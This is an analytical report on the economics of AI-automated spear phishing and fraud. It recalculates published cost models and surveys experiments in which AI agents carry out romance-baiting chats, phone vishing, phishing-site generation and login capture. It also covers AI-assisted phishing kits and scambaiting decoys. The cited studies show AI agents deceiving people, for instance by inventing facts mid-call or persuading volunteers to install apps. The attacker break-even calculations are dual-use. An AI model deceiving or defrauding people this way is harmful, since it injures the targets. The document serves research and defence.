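Neither version of the paper shows how the figure of fifty was calculated. It probably comes from the 2024 preprint by Heiding, Lermen and colleagues, *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns*, which used a Russian wage of $5.47 an hour, whereas the 2026 paper uses the global average. At that wage and the highest conversion rate, a human expert earned $6.1 an hour and the automated system earned $338.6, about 55 times as much. The expert lost money in every other case, so no other case gives a meaningful ratio.

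With the lower wage in the 2026 paper, the same comparison gives a 36-fold difference ($341.9 against $9.4). At the middle conversion rate, where the expert now makes a small profit, the difference is 82-fold ($98.0 against $1.2). The claimed figure is still 50-fold.

All these ratios compare profit per hour of human work, not profit per target. At the global average wage and the middle conversion rate, the expert makes $0.60 per person targeted and the automated system makes $1.63, or 2.7 times as much. At the highest conversion rate, the automated system makes only 1.2 times as much. An attacker with 10,000 names would therefore make somewhat more from each name by automating, though not fifty times more, and would finish the list in a small fraction of the working time.

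The profit per hour also depends heavily on the one minute of human time allotted to each automated email. Heiding and colleagues say elsewhere that full automation removes all manual work, so the minute is assumed rather than measured. Doubling it would halve the profit per hour, and reducing it toward zero would make the profit per hour grow without limit.

### Problems with the inputs

The most damaging problem is that the model includes 15 minutes of labour for every generic email sent, although an attacker writes such an email once and sends it to everyone. At the US wage, that adds $8.64 to the cost of each email and guarantees a loss. If the attacker spreads the 15 minutes over 10,000 recipients, the labour costs less than a tenth of a cent per email, and a loss of $8.28 per email becomes a profit of 36 cents. The finding that generic phishing usually loses money is therefore an artefact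 of this assumption. *Devising and Detecting Phishing*, a 2023 paper by some of the same researchers, correctly counted the 15 minutes once and divided the cost among all 112 recipients.

Similarly, the model combines the click rate of a shared human expert email with the cost of individual ones. The experts wrote one email for the whole group, but the model counts 30 minutes for each recipient, roughly how long the researchers took per person when they researched and wrote to four people individually. Spreading 30 minutes over the 24 people who received the shared email gives 75 seconds each, which turns the expert's loss of $31.1 an hour at the US wage into a profit of $48. With 30 similar recipients, the expert would do slightly better than the automated system.

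The payoff of $136 comes from a web page of industry statistics. Heiding and colleagues call it deliberately conservative and suggest that real payoffs range from about $10 to more than $10,000. They also assume that people who click are worth as much, on average, as people who don't. An average can be a poor guide because, as Herley argued, a few people hold most of the value. Victims are also concentrated in a few campaigns. In *Sunrise to Sunset*, Oest, Zhang and colleagues (2020) traced 89% of the victims in their data to a small number of highly successful campaigns, so most campaigns must do much worse than average.

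The conversion rates come from legitimate online marketing. The lowest is for real estate, the highest is for food and drink, and the median across industries is 2.35%. Buying something online has little in common with being defrauded, and the researchers used these rates only because they found no credible figures for phishing.

Data from real attacks offer a partial check. *Handcrafted Fraud and Extortion* (Benko, Margolis and colleagues, 2014) studied criminals who broke into Google accounts by hand. In a sample of 100 phishing pages, 13.7% of visitors submitted the form, though the rate ranged from 3% to 45% between pages. The hijackers had the right password for 75% of the accounts they tried. Multiplying the two suggests that about one visitor in ten gives away a working password. For 2.35% of clicks to end in a gain, the attacker would have to make money from about 23% of those passwords.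 That seems high for consumer accounts, given how hard it is to move stolen money, but it isn't absurd. The top rate of 7.9% would require 77%, which is very hard to believe.

The model also leaves out all labour after the target clicks. This makes automation look better than it is, because that labour costs the same whether a person or an AI wrote the email.

### The same calculation with German click rates

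Czybik and colleagues provide better data for most of these inputs. They spent $20 on web searches and used a single graphics card for about 50 hours, which they priced at a rental rate of $2 an hour. The total was about $120 for 4,010 emails, or three cents each. (Their introduction gives a budget of $150 for 3,310 people, or four and a half cents each.) Extracting facts and building profiles took 59% of the computing time, and the researcher who wrote emails by hand spent five of every seven minutes reading, so reconnaissance took most of the time with or without automation.

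Three cents is within the range of other estimates, although most of those cover only the writing.

| Source | Cost of one targeted email |
|---|---|
| Pourabbas Vafa and colleagues, writing only | $0.002 to $0.004 |
| Julian Hazell's *Spear Phishing With Large Language Models* (2023), writing only | Under 1 cent with GPT-3.5, a few cents with GPT-4 |
| Czybik and colleagues, search, research and writing | $0.03 |
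| Heiding and colleagues, search, research and writing | $0.04 |
| *SpearBot* (2024), repeated drafting with GPT-4 | $0.13 to $0.15 |

The estimates in the rest of this section are new calculations from the two teams' data, and neither team has published them. They rest on the following assumptions:

- An automated targeted email costs four cents: three for search and computing, and one for domains, as in the model by Heiding and colleagues.
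- A human-written targeted email costs seven minutes of labour plus one cent for domains.
- A generic email costs one cent, because the writing time is negligible once an attacker spreads it over thousands of people.
- The click rates are those of people with public information in the German experiment, counted per email sent because the attacker also pays for emails that bounce.
- The emails reach the inbox if the address works. If a filter blocked half of them, every cost per click would double.

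| | Cost per email | Click rate per email sent | Cost per click |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generic | $0.01 | 5.3% | $0.19 |
| Automated targeted | $0.04 | 10.0% | $0.40 |
| Human-written targeted, global average wage | $0.27 | 24.0% | $1.14 |
| Human-written targeted, US wage | $4.04 | 24.0% | $16.84 |

Automation cuts the cost per click on a targeted email by 98% for an attacker who would otherwise pay US wages, and by 65% for one who would otherwise pay the global average wage. At the global average wage, human-written emails cost nearly seven times as much to produce as automated ones, but they get 2.4 times as many clicks.

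The true saving probably lies between these two figures. Few people with the skills of the researcher who wrote the German emails work for $2.25 an hour, but criminals can hire in countries where wages are far below those in the US. In the original model, the assumed wage alone determined whether manual phishing was profitable at the middle conversion rate. The human expert lost $2.0 an hour in the 2024 preprint and gained $1.2 an hour in the 2026 paper, which assumed a lower wage.

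When wages are low, the price of computing also matters. An automated email that cost 15 cents to produce, as in *SpearBot*, and got the same 10% click rate would cost $1.60 per click, more than a click from a human-written email costs at the global average wage.

Generic emails are still the cheapest way to get clicks. An attacker who switches from generic to automated targeted emails for 1,000 people pays $30 more and gets about 46 more clicks, or about $0.65 per extra click. The headline click rates of 10.0% and 4.1% would give $0.51, but they come from different groups of people. The one-cent figure for a generic email may be too high. The bulk price in the MIT lecture notes was less than a hundredth of a cent, although emails sent that cheaply are more likely to be filtered as spam.

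### Who becomes worth targeting

An attack breaks even when the payoff per conversion equals the cost per click divided by the conversion rate. An automated email that costs $0.40 per click and converts 2.35% of clicks needs a payoff of about $17 per conversion.

| Conversion rate | Automated | Human-written, global average wage | Human-written, US wage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6% | $67 | $189 | $2,806 |
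| 2.35% | $17 | $48 | $716 |
| 7.9% | $5 | $14 | $213 |

These thresholds support part of the mass-attack view. For an attacker who would otherwise pay US wages, automation makes everyone worth between $17 and $716 a possible target, and that range includes many ordinary people. For an attacker with access to cheap labour, automation lowers the threshold only from $48 to $17. Human-written emails were already profitable at that wage, given the $136 payoff that Heiding and colleagues assumed.

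An email that breaks even may still earn the attacker less than a different kind of email sent to the same person. A generic email to someone with public information breaks even at a payoff of about $8. Tailoring it automatically costs $0.65 per extra click, so it is worth doing only if the payoff is above about $28. Having a person write the email costs another 23 cents per email at the global average wage and gets 14 more clicks per hundred emails. That is $1.66 per extra click, which is worth paying if the payoff is above about $71. At the US wage, each of those extra clicks costs $28.52, and the payoff has to be above about $1,200.

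| Payoff per victim | Most profitable email, global average wage | Most profitable email, US wage |
|---|---|---|
| Under $8 | None | None |
| $8 to $28 | Generic | Generic |
| $28 to $71 | Automated targeted | Automated targeted |
| $71 to $1,200 | Human-written targeted | Automated targeted |
| Over $1,200 | Human-written targeted | Human-written targeted |

This table uses the middle conversion rate and assumes that the attacker can hire as many writers as the campaign needs. Automated emails are the best choice only for a middle range of payoffs, and that range is narrow when wages are low. Its lower limit is uncertain because it depends on how much tailoring raises the click rate. If the increase were only a quarter, the low end of the margin of error, automated targeting would not beat generic phishing until the payoff reached about $64.

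The average loss in business email compromise complaints to the FBI is about $123,000, far above both upper limits. If the German click rates applied to such frauds, an attacker would do better to pay a skilled writer, even at US wages, than to save four dollars per email.

These results depend on human-written emails getting more clicks than automated ones, an advantage that may not last. If an automated email costing four cents got the same 24% click rate as the human-written ones, each click would cost 17 cents. The lowest payoff at which automated targeted emails are the most profitable choice would then fall to about $7, and they would remain the most profitable at every higher payoff. Heiding and colleagues found equal click rates in their small experiment. Models much better than the small ones in the German system now exist, so automation is probably the most profitable choice over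 a wider range of payoffs than the table suggests.

### How large a campaign has to be

An attacker who builds an automated system also has a fixed cost. Heiding and colleagues estimate that theirs took 260 hours to develop, which comes to $16,120 at $62 an hour, the average US wage for a machine learning engineer. Dividing this by the profit per email gives the number of people the attacker has to target to recover the money. They get 9,878 people using the middle conversion rate and the global average wage for the phisher.

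That figure assumes a click rate of 53.8%, which came from volunteers who expected emails about their field. At a click rate of 10%, the expected revenue per email falls from $1.72 to 32 cents. The costs in the original model, including the minute of human time, are just under nine cents per email, which leaves a profit of about 23 cents. The attacker then has to target about 69,000 people.

| Conversion rate | Break-even campaign, 53.8% click rate | Break-even campaign, 10% click rate |
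|---|---|---|
| 0.6% | 45,860 | Never breaks even |
| 2.35% | 9,878 | About 69,000 |
| 7.9% | 2,832 | About 16,000 |

At the lowest conversion rate, each email brings in about eight cents and costs nearly nine, so a larger campaign loses more money. Leaving out the minute of human time and using the four-cent cost from the German data would reduce the number of people an attacker needs to target from 69,000 to about 58,000. Most workplaces have far fewer people than that. An attacker would need the staff of about 14 to 17 universities like the one in the German experiment, where 4,010 people had public information.

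The development cost is even less certain than the click rate. The estimate assumes an American engineer's wage for the developer but $2.25 an hour for the phisher. If the developer also worked for $2.25 an hour, the system would cost $585 and pay for itself after about 2,500 targets. Few competent developers would work for that little, but Czybik and colleagues say their own system was straightforward to build from freely available parts, and a modern coding agent could probably shorten the work. An attacker who buys or rents a finished tool avoids most of this cost.

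Heiding and colleagues also say that automated phishing becomes more profitable than human-written phishing in groups of around 5,000 people, whatever the conversion rate. This figure seems to be left over from the preprint, which used a higher wage. That made human-written emails more expensive, so automation became more profitable at about 6,200 people. With the wage in the 2026 paper, that happens at about 15,500. With the German click rates, a payoff of $136 and the global average wage, automation never becomes more profitable, because a human-written email makes 49 cents per target and an automated one makes 28. At the US wage, human-written emails lose more than $3 each, so an attacker can profit only by automating, and only if the campaign is large enough to pay for the software.

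### How work after the click limits the saving

The estimates so far leave out wages for the person who logs into the account, looks for something of value or answers the victim's questions. If that work takes the same time whether a person or an AI wrote the email, it adds the same amount to the cost of each click, so automation saves a smaller share of the total.

The German researcher's seven minutes per email and 24% click rate amount to about 29 minutes of writing and research per click. Even if automated emails cost nothing at all, the most that automation could save is therefore

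largest possible saving = 1 + 29 ÷ (minutes of human work after each click).

If each click leads to 29 minutes of further work, automation can at most halve the total cost. This limit is nearly the same at any wage, because almost all the costs are labour, with or without automation. Automation could save a larger share if targeted emails took longer to write. At 34 minutes per email and the same click rate, the limit would be half only if each click led to about 140 minutes of further work.

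In the real break-ins covered by the Google hijacking study, hijackers spent an average of three minutes judging whether an account was worth exploiting, mostly by searching the mailbox for financial terms. They abandoned accounts that didn't seem valuable and spent another 15 to 20 minutes on the promising ones. If one click in ten produces a working password and each account takes about 20 minutes, the work averages two minutes per click. This estimate is high because it assumes that the hijackers fully exploit every account.

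Frauds that depend on conversation take longer, but no one seems to have measured how long, so the 20 and 60 minutes in the next table are only illustrations.

| Human work after each click | Saving from automation, global average wage | Saving from automation, US wage | Largest possible saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.8-fold | 42-fold | No limit |
| 2 minutes | 2.5-fold | 12-fold | 16-fold |
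| 20 minutes | 1.6-fold | 2.4-fold | 2.5-fold |
| 60 minutes | 1.3-fold | 1.5-fold | 1.5-fold |

For password theft, automating the emails still gives an attacker who pays US wages a twelvefold saving if each click requires two minutes of work, lowering the smallest payoff worth targeting from $766 to $66. If each click requires 20 minutes, most of the advantage disappears. The smallest worthwhile payoff at the US wage is then $507 with automated emails and about $1,200 with human-written ones, so the $136 victims are unprofitable either way. At the global average wage, it is $49 with automated emails and $80 with human-written ones.

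Once the emails are automated, cheaper models hardly help such an attacker. At the US wage, 20 minutes of follow-up work per click makes up 97% of the cost, so even free emails would save only 3%.

The later work also takes time that a small gang may not have. A campaign of 69,000 emails with a 10% click rate produces about 6,900 clicks. One person working full time could handle them in about six weeks at two minutes each, but would need more than a year at 20 minutes each. By then, many victims would have changed their passwords or forgotten the conversation. The attacker could hire more people or pursue only the most promising responses. The second option would put the attacker back in the position Herley described, using scarce labour only on people who look valuable.

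An agent that also did the later work would remove this limit, but it would not necessarily be cheaper than a person. *Beyond Success Rate* (Kassianik, Nelson and Singer, 2026) measured what AI agents cost on a set of hacking puzzles. Each solved puzzle cost between about $1 and $4 in model fees, excluding two models that refused nearly all the tasks. These puzzles are different from searching a mailbox or reassuring an accounts clerk, so the prices are only a rough guide to what an agent might cost per victim. Twenty minutes of human work costs $11.52 at the US wage, well above that range, but only 75 cents at the global average wage.

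## Whether AI agents can do the work that follows the click

Cheaper emails save an attacker little if a person still has to spend 20 minutes on everyone who responds. To save much more, the attacker would need an agent to do the later work too: answering the target's doubts, making phone calls, building a fake site, capturing the login and finding something valuable in the account. Researchers have tested AI on all of these tasks, but mostly one at a time and with models much less capable than the best of December 2026.

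### Keeping up a conversation

In romance-baiting, scammers befriend or court someone by text for weeks and then steer them towards a fake cryptocurrency investment. For *Love, Lies, and Language Models*, Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues (2025) interviewed 145 people who had worked in such operations, many of whom had been trafficked. In one division of about 300 people in Myanmar, 87% of the staff found victims and built their trust. The other 13% ran the division, laundered the money and talked victims into investing.

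The researchers then tested whether AI could do the trust-building. For seven days, 22 volunteers from a university community chatted on WhatsApp with two partners, spending at least 15 minutes a day on each. The volunteers believed both partners were people, but one was an agent built on Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4o. On the last day, each partner asked the volunteer to install a harmless app, which stood in for the fake investment platform. The AI persuaded 46% of the volunteers (about ten people), while the human partners persuaded 18% (about four). The volunteers also reported trusting the AI more.

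The human partners were university recruits with six hours of training, who took part as part of their regular jobs. Real scammers have months of practice, and some work under threat of violence. The two partners also recommended different apps. The volunteers had agreed to keep talking, whereas a real target can stop replying at any time. The agent could clearly hold a friendly conversation for a week, but the trial gives little idea of how it would compare with a professional scammer.

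Criminals already used AI for part of this work. All 34 insiders whom Gressel and colleagues interviewed from late 2024 onwards said they used ChatGPT every day, mainly to translate, polish or draft replies that a worker then pasted into the chat. None described an operation that had fully automated the trust-building. Insiders said the main obstacle was cost, because trafficked workers were still cheaper than a model. The study can't confirm this because it doesn't report the cost of its own AI conversations.

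Model providers would have trouble spotting romance-baiting conversations because they look like ordinary friendship. Three moderation tools flagged between 1.6% and 18.8% of 250 simulated dialogues, and the researchers judged every flag a false alarm.

### Honest persuasion and fraud

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) provides much stronger evidence on live persuasion. In 18,978 text conversations with 6,923 people, AI models were more persuasive than ordinary volunteers, professional canvassers and elite debaters, including four world champions. The debaters shifted people's views on policy questions by 8.3 points on a 100-point scale, and the AI shifted them by 4.6 points more. In another experiment, participants could donate any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with a neutral chat, talking to a canvasser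 raised the average donation by about 7 pence, while talking to the AI raised it by about 21 pence.

The AI seems to have won by saying more. It answered in under a second with nearly 300 words and made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When the researchers limited it to the length and speed of the debaters' messages, it did no better than debaters with extra coaching. A fraudster's agent would often face the same limit, because a supplier who answers a question with 300 words in under a second doesn't seem human. Even so, an agent that is only as persuasive as an expert debater is more persuasive than the people most fraudsters could hire.

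Fraud is harder than this. The participants had agreed to a paid conversation and risked at most £1 on a real charity. A fraudster may be asking for over $100,000, and has to maintain a false identity with someone who can stop replying or ask a colleague. The victim can also ring the real supplier, and good arguments won't help the fraudster after that.

One finding does favour fraudsters. False claims persuaded people about as well as true ones, and participants could hardly tell when their partner was making things up. This fits Schneier and Raghavan's argument that falsehoods a model states confidently help a scam, at least when the victim doesn't know the facts.

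### Speaking by phone

*On the Feasibility of Fully AI-automated Vishing Attacks* (Figueiredo, Carvalho and colleagues, 2024) tests ViKing, a system that combines GPT-4 Turbo with commercial speech software to carry out phishing by phone, or vishing. The researchers recruited 240 people online to play a secretary at an invented company, and each person took three calls. In one of the calls, ViKing tried to get the chief executive's direct number, or the secretary's password or social security number, all fictitious.

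It succeeded with 124 people (52%). The success rate fell from 77% among people who had received no warning to 58%, 38% and 33% in groups given increasingly explicit warnings. It was 44% for passwords and 61% for phone numbers.

Each ViKing attempt cost about 39 cents, or between 50 cents and $1.16 per success, depending on the warning. The average attempt lasted 109 seconds. At the wages in Heiding and colleagues' cost model, a human caller would cost $1.05 for that time in the US but only 7 cents at the global average, not counting unanswered calls. As in the romance-baiting operations, AI was cheaper than well-paid labour but not cheaper than the lowest-paid. Speech synthesis accounted for 72% of ViKing's cost, so the comparison depends heavily on its price.

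The success rates are probably too high, because the participants' task was to take calls and be helpful, and the secrets they gave away were not their own. On the other hand, the voices were far from perfect. Once they knew the truth, 82% of participants said they had recognised the AI immediately or after a few exchanges. Some of that may be hindsight, but people may also have recognised an automated caller without suspecting fraud, since honest companies use automated callers too.

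When one participant asked whether the caller knew the chief executive's name, ViKing made one up, and the participant ended the call. Employees often know facts that an agent can't guess, so it has less room to bluff in targeted fraud than in a romance scam between strangers.

### Building a convincing site

Malloy and Tegawende (2026), in *Assessing Spear-Phishing Website Generation in Large Language Model Coding Agents*, asked 40 models to copy a real website, giving each model five different prompts. They report results for 37. Of those, 21 produced at least one site that ran without repairs, and nine did so every time. In total, 82 of 185 attempts (44%) worked. Two models, Claude Opus 4.5 and Mistral Medium 3, refused the task. No attempt took more than 15 minutes, and none with a recorded price cost more than $1.70.

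Most of the working sites were much poorer copies than the best ones. The researchers compared screenshots pixel by pixel and scored the sites from 0% for the least similar to 100% for the most similar. GPT-5, GPT-5-Codex and GPT-5.2-Codex scored above 90%, GPT-5.1-Codex scored 54%, and no other model exceeded 31%. Because the scale is relative, even 100% doesn't mean a site would fool anyone. The sites ran only on the researchers' own computers, and no one tried to log in to them.

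Coding agents' ability to copy websites may not change the economics of phishing much. An attacker needs only one good copy of a widely used login page, which is a fixed cost, and phishing-as-a-service businesses already rent out such copies. A coding agent helps most when the attacker wants a copy of a site that only one company uses.

### Capturing a login and using it

*Voice-Enabled AI Agents can Perform Common Scams* (Fang, Bowman and Kang, 2024) tested the step that ViKing left out. The agents, built on GPT-4o, asked for a username and password over a voice call, entered them on the real website, asked for the login code if necessary and then used the account. A researcher played a gullible, cooperative victim, so the test measured how well the agents could use websites rather than how well they could persuade people.

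The agents completed 9 of 25 attempts (36%). The reported average cost of under 75 cents covers only the successful attempts. The last column of the table is a new estimate, calculated as if failed attempts cost as much as successful ones.

| Task | Successes | Cost of a successful attempt | Cost per success, including failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log in to a Gmail account | 3 of 5 | $0.28 | $0.47 |
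| Log in to an Instagram account | 2 of 5 | $0.19 | $0.48 |
| Transfer cryptocurrency | 2 of 5 | $0.12 | $0.30 |
| Obtain a gift card | 1 of 5 | $0.17 | $0.85 |
| Transfer money from a bank account | 1 of 5 | $2.51 | $12.55 |

The bank transfer took 26 actions, and the agent recovered from several errors. Many of the failures in the other tasks came from misheard usernames and passwords. Today's models would probably do much better at listening and navigating, so these success rates are mostly of historical interest. The bank transfer is also less alarming than it sounds, because the agent did not have to withdraw the money through a money mule.

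### What criminals can rent

A criminal no longer has to assemble these stages alone. EvilTokens, a phishing-as-a-service kit that appeared in February 2026, targeted Microsoft accounts through a sign-in method meant for devices without a proper keyboard, such as smart TVs. The victim enters a short code on Microsoft's genuine website and unknowingly approves the attacker's login, so the attacker needs neither a password nor a fake login page.

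According to IntelFusions' *Microsoft disrupts AI phishing kit that hit 12,000 inboxes* (2026), customers paid $1,500 to start and $500 a month after that for 44 ready-made email themes, hosting, and an AI assistant that read a stolen mailbox and worked out who in the company could move money. SC Media's *EvilTokens phishing service scales attacks 1,380% with AI integration* (2026) gives a different price range, $600 to $1,500, citing a report by the security company Huntress. According to Microsoft's April 2026 findings, cited in Cisco Talos' *ARToken inside an EvilTokens affiliate panel targeting Microsoft 365*, the kit could also keep an attacker's access alive by automatically registering a new device.

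Renting greatly reduces the fixed cost. At the German click rates, an attacker who builds a system has to target about 58,000 people to recover the cost, while one who rents EvilTokens at its $1,500 starting price has to target about 5,400.

The mailbox assistant matters more for the later stages. If software does the sorting that the Google account hijackers did by hand, an attacker can break into accounts indiscriminately and look for the valuable ones afterwards. That would weaken Herley's point that targeted attackers have to recognise wealthy victims before breaking in.

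Athena StealthRoute, which researchers at the email security company Abnormal AI first noticed in August 2026, covers fewer stages. Maundrill (2026) reports in *New PhaaS Platform Uses AI to Craft Phishing Lures and Mask Malicious Activity* that it combines AI tools for writing lures with link management and harmless-looking pages that hide the attack from security scanners. It relies on outside services to steal logins.

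| | EvilTokens | Athena StealthRoute |
|---|---|---|
| Stages in the kit | Lure, hosting, login capture, continued access, search of the mailbox | Lure, links and domains, concealment |
| Reported price | $1,500 plus $500 a month, or $600 to $1,500 | None reported |
| Observed use | Over 12,000 inboxes at more than 10,000 organisations | About 89,700 messages at some 2,280 organisations in six months |
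| Who counted | Microsoft | Abnormal AI |

These counts are evidence that criminals used the kits, but not that they used the AI features. Abnormal AI identified the messages by a distinctive pattern in their links, which would be the same whether a person or a model wrote the text. Microsoft counted compromised inboxes, which an attacker still has to turn into money. Huntress' *EvilTokens and the Rise of AI-Powered Phishing* comes closer to measuring AI use. It reports that no two lures were identical across 344 victim organisations in one wave. Even that doesn't establish that anyone had researched the recipients, since software can vary a message without using any information about them.

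Microsoft and the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase announced in September 2026 that they had taken down EvilTokens (Roberts, 2026, *Microsoft and Coinbase probe leads to arrest of crooks behind 'EvilTokens'*). Fadilpašić (2026), in *Microsoft takes down AI-boosted phishing tool that hit 12,000 accounts*, reports two arrests and the seizure of dozens of websites.

### What the 1,380% rise starts from

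Huntress observed 1,380% more device-code phishing of all kinds in the first four months of 2026 than in the second half of 2025, according to Axios' *Phishing enters automation era* (2026). SC Media presents this figure as the growth of EvilTokens over the previous year, which can't be right because EvilTokens launched in mid-February 2026, according to Paubox's *EvilTokens device code phishing attacks surge 1,380%*.

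A rise of 1,380% means nearly 15 times as many attacks, but the web page for Huntress's report gives the percentage without the number of attacks. Paubox reports that two waves made up more than half of the incidents, which allows a guess at the total. If each wave hit 344 organisations and each organisation counted as one incident, there were at most about 1,400 incidents in the four months and fewer than 100 in the six months before. The increase would then be real, but attackers would have hardly used the technique before it.

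Estimates of the increase also vary by source. ThaiCERT's *Surge in Device Code Phishing Attacks* (2026) had already put it at 37-fold by April and mentioned at least 11 kits. Such figures show that attackers very quickly adopted one way of capturing logins, and some may have switched from older methods. The figures can't separate AI's effect from that of a sign-in method that was easy to abuse.

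### Decoys that talk to scammers

Defenders can automate conversation too. *An analysis of scam baiting calls* (2023) studied calls in which people deliberately waste scammers' time, with the aim of building AI "victim bots" that would do the same. Lost time hurts a human scammer, but an AI agent that answers messages for a few cents loses almost nothing by talking to a bot, so victim bots seem ineffective against such agents.

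Decoys can still find out which account a scammer wants the money sent to, so that a bank can close it. *The Promise of Strategic Agentic Scambaiting* (Satyam, Siadati and colleagues, 2026) cites a real deployment with more than 2,600 conversations. In about 32% of those that developed far enough, the scammer revealed such details, after ten turns on average.

Another simulation covers the case where both sides use agents. The simulated scammer can't see whether the other party is a victim or a decoy, and decides after each message whether to continue, probe or give up. The scammer has 50 mule accounts and loses one each time a decoy learns that account's details. At the starting point, 30% of the people the scammer contacts are decoys.

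The researchers then made the scammer's messages cheaper. In separate runs, they had the scammer contact more people without adding decoys, so decoys made up a smaller share of those contacted. Multiplying the researchers' average payoffs by the number of conversations gives the scammer's total payoff in the model's units.

| Simulated campaign | Payoff per conversation | Conversations before the accounts run out | Total payoff |
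|---|---|---|---|
| Normal cost per message | 29.3 | 758 | 22,200 |
| One-eighth of the cost | 40.1 | 543 | 21,800 |
| Normal number of contacts | 27.3 | 1,077 | 29,400 |
| Eight times as many contacts | 51.8 | 3,934 | 203,800 |

Cheaper messages raise the simulated scammer's payoff per conversation by 37% but leave the total payoff almost unchanged. A scammer who pays less for each message has less reason to abandon a suspicious conversation, and so reveals accounts to decoys more often. Reaching more people, by contrast, multiplies the total payoff by about seven. Automation therefore helps the simulated scammer mainly when it extends the campaign to people whom the decoys don't cover.

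The model probably overestimates that last effect. Its simulated scammers lose a mule account only when a decoy exposes it, not when a real victim or a bank reports it. Real mule accounts often last for a single transfer, so a scammer who reached eight times as many victims would also need many more accounts.

The scams would become unprofitable on average only if decoys made up at least 55% to 60% of the scammer's contacts, or roughly 120 to 150 decoys for every 100 real people. Satyam and colleagues stress that these thresholds depend on their assumptions and are not forecasts. No single company could supply even half that many decoys, but a smaller number could still help banks find and close accounts.

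### Stages that still need people

The insiders Gressel and colleagues interviewed said that senior specialists always took over when it was time to take the victim's money. This stage is short, but a mistake can waste weeks of conversation. A failed attempt to log in to a stolen account costs an agent's owner less than a dollar, while a clumsy answer at the end of a romance scam can cost the scammers tens of thousands. Criminals may therefore keep people in this role long after a model could do the job adequately.

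Some password theft also still involves people. *ZeroTokens Phishing Platform Steers Attacks in Real Time* (Mascellino, 2026) describes a kit that targets 53 financial brands and gives its operators live control of victims' sessions. Someone has to be at the keyboard when the victim responds. This is a likely job for an agent because it resembles what the 2024 voice agents did, but the kit's customers were still doing it themselves in August 2026.

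Recruiting and managing money mules also remains human work, and none of these trials tried to automate it.

In the Myanmar division, about 39 people, or 13%, handled the final persuasion, the laundering and the management. If AI did the work of the other 260 or so for free, the syndicate would save the cost of keeping them, but the specialists among the 39 could still complete only a limited number of frauds a month. The syndicate would gain more by using the AI's conversations to find richer and more trusting victims for these specialists than by sending them more victims of the same kind.

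## Whether attack volume and targeting have changed

If AI agents have turned targeted phishing into a mass attack, crime records should show evidence of it.

| | Mass-attack view | Sceptics' view |
|---|---|---|
| Number of phishing messages | Rises sharply | May rise, but filters and recipients ignore most of the extra messages |
| Share of messages that are tailored | Rises everywhere | Rises mainly where payments are large |
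| Who is attacked | More people and firms with little money or authority | Much the same people and firms as before |
| Average loss per victim | Falls | Stays level or rises |

A rise in volume alone would be consistent with both views, so the average loss and the choice of victims are better tests. The records also lag behind the technology. The FBI's latest annual figures end in December 2025, and the main study of machine-written email ends in April 2025.

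### Phishing counts before and after ChatGPT

The FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center (IC3) collects reports from victims, most of them in the US. The Anti-Phishing Working Group (APWG), an industry association, counts phishing websites that its members and the public report. The FBI figures from 2023 onwards come from the *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026), and the yearly website totals for 2024 and 2025 come from APWG (2026).

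| Year | FBI phishing complaints | Reported phishing losses | FBI complaints of business email compromise | Reported losses from it | Phishing sites (APWG) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | About 115,000 | – | – | – | – |
| 2023 | 298,878 | $19 million | 21,489 | $2.95 billion | 3.9 million in nine months |
| 2024 | 193,407 | $70 million | 21,442 | $2.77 billion | 3.76 million |
| 2025 | 191,561 | $216 million | 24,768 | $3.05 billion | 3.8 million |
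| 2026, first half | – | – | – | – | 2.04 million |

Neither count of phishing has shown a lasting rise since ChatGPT's release in November 2022. Heiding and colleagues wrote in a 2024 preprint that phishing complaints to the FBI rose by over 200% between 2019 and 2023, but the figures they give show a rise of about 160%. Most of that period was before ChatGPT, and complaints fell by 35% in 2024. Losses from all internet crime also grew faster before ChatGPT, by 64% in 2021 and 49% in 2022, compared with 21% to 33% a year since.

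APWG's count of phishing sites peaked at 1.62 million in the first quarter of 2023. Two quarters later it was down to about a million, which the *Phishing Activity Trends Report, 3rd Quarter 2023* describes as a return to the levels of late 2021. The count for the second quarter of 2026 was 1.07 million, 10% more than in the previous quarter, according to the *Phishing Activity Trends Report, 2nd Quarter 2026* (2026). But the total for the first half of 2026 was about 4% below that for the first half of 2025.

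Quarterly changes are easy to misread. The Cybercrime Information Center's *Phishing Activity*, a separate count, found 43% more phishing reports in May to July 2026 than in the previous three months, but only 15% more than in the same months of 2025, when the Center counted 1.92 million.

APWG's count could also miss a switch to tailored messages entirely. It counts each phishing site once, even if attackers advertise it through thousands of customised links. Sending 10,000 tailored emails that lead to the same site therefore adds one to the total, as sending 10,000 identical ones would, and a fake invoice with no link adds nothing. APWG does count distinct subject lines, which should multiply if every recipient gets a different email. It counted 81,710 in the third quarter of 2025, 35,583 in the first quarter of 2026 and 83,951 in the second. Some of that swing may be artificial, because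 email systems sometimes stop users from forwarding phishing messages to APWG.

The FBI's phishing losses are weak evidence against the mass-attack view, because the way people file complaints, or the way the FBI records them, has probably changed. The average loss per complaint rose from $63 in 2023 to $1,127 in 2025, when cheap targeting should have lowered it. But people aged 60 and over filed 2,856 phishing complaints in 2023, under 1% of the total, and 48,064 in 2025, or 25%. The mix of victims is unlikely to have changed that fast. In 2023, complaints from this age group accounted for 18% of the losses, so many of the other complaints probably came from people who gave no age and had lost nothing. If fewer such people filed complaints in later years, the number of complaints would fall and the average loss would rise without any change in the crime.

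### More attempts at invoice fraud, but few more victims

Business email compromise is a better test, because the FBI's figures for it are steadier and the security company Fortra also counts attempts for APWG. APWG's *Phishing Activity Trends Report, 1st Quarter 2025* gives a 33% rise in attempts to obtain a wire transfer over the previous quarter. APWG's figures for the next three quarters show further rises of 27%, 57% and 136%. Attempts in the last quarter of 2025 were therefore about six times the level of late 2024, and the average for the year was about three times that level.

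Complaints to the FBI rose by only 16% in 2025, and losses by 10%. If Fortra's customers were typical, the share of attempts that led to a complaint fell by about 60%. Herley's model predicts such a fall when attacks become cheaper. The share would also fall if money mules were scarce, as sceptics argue, or if filters improved.

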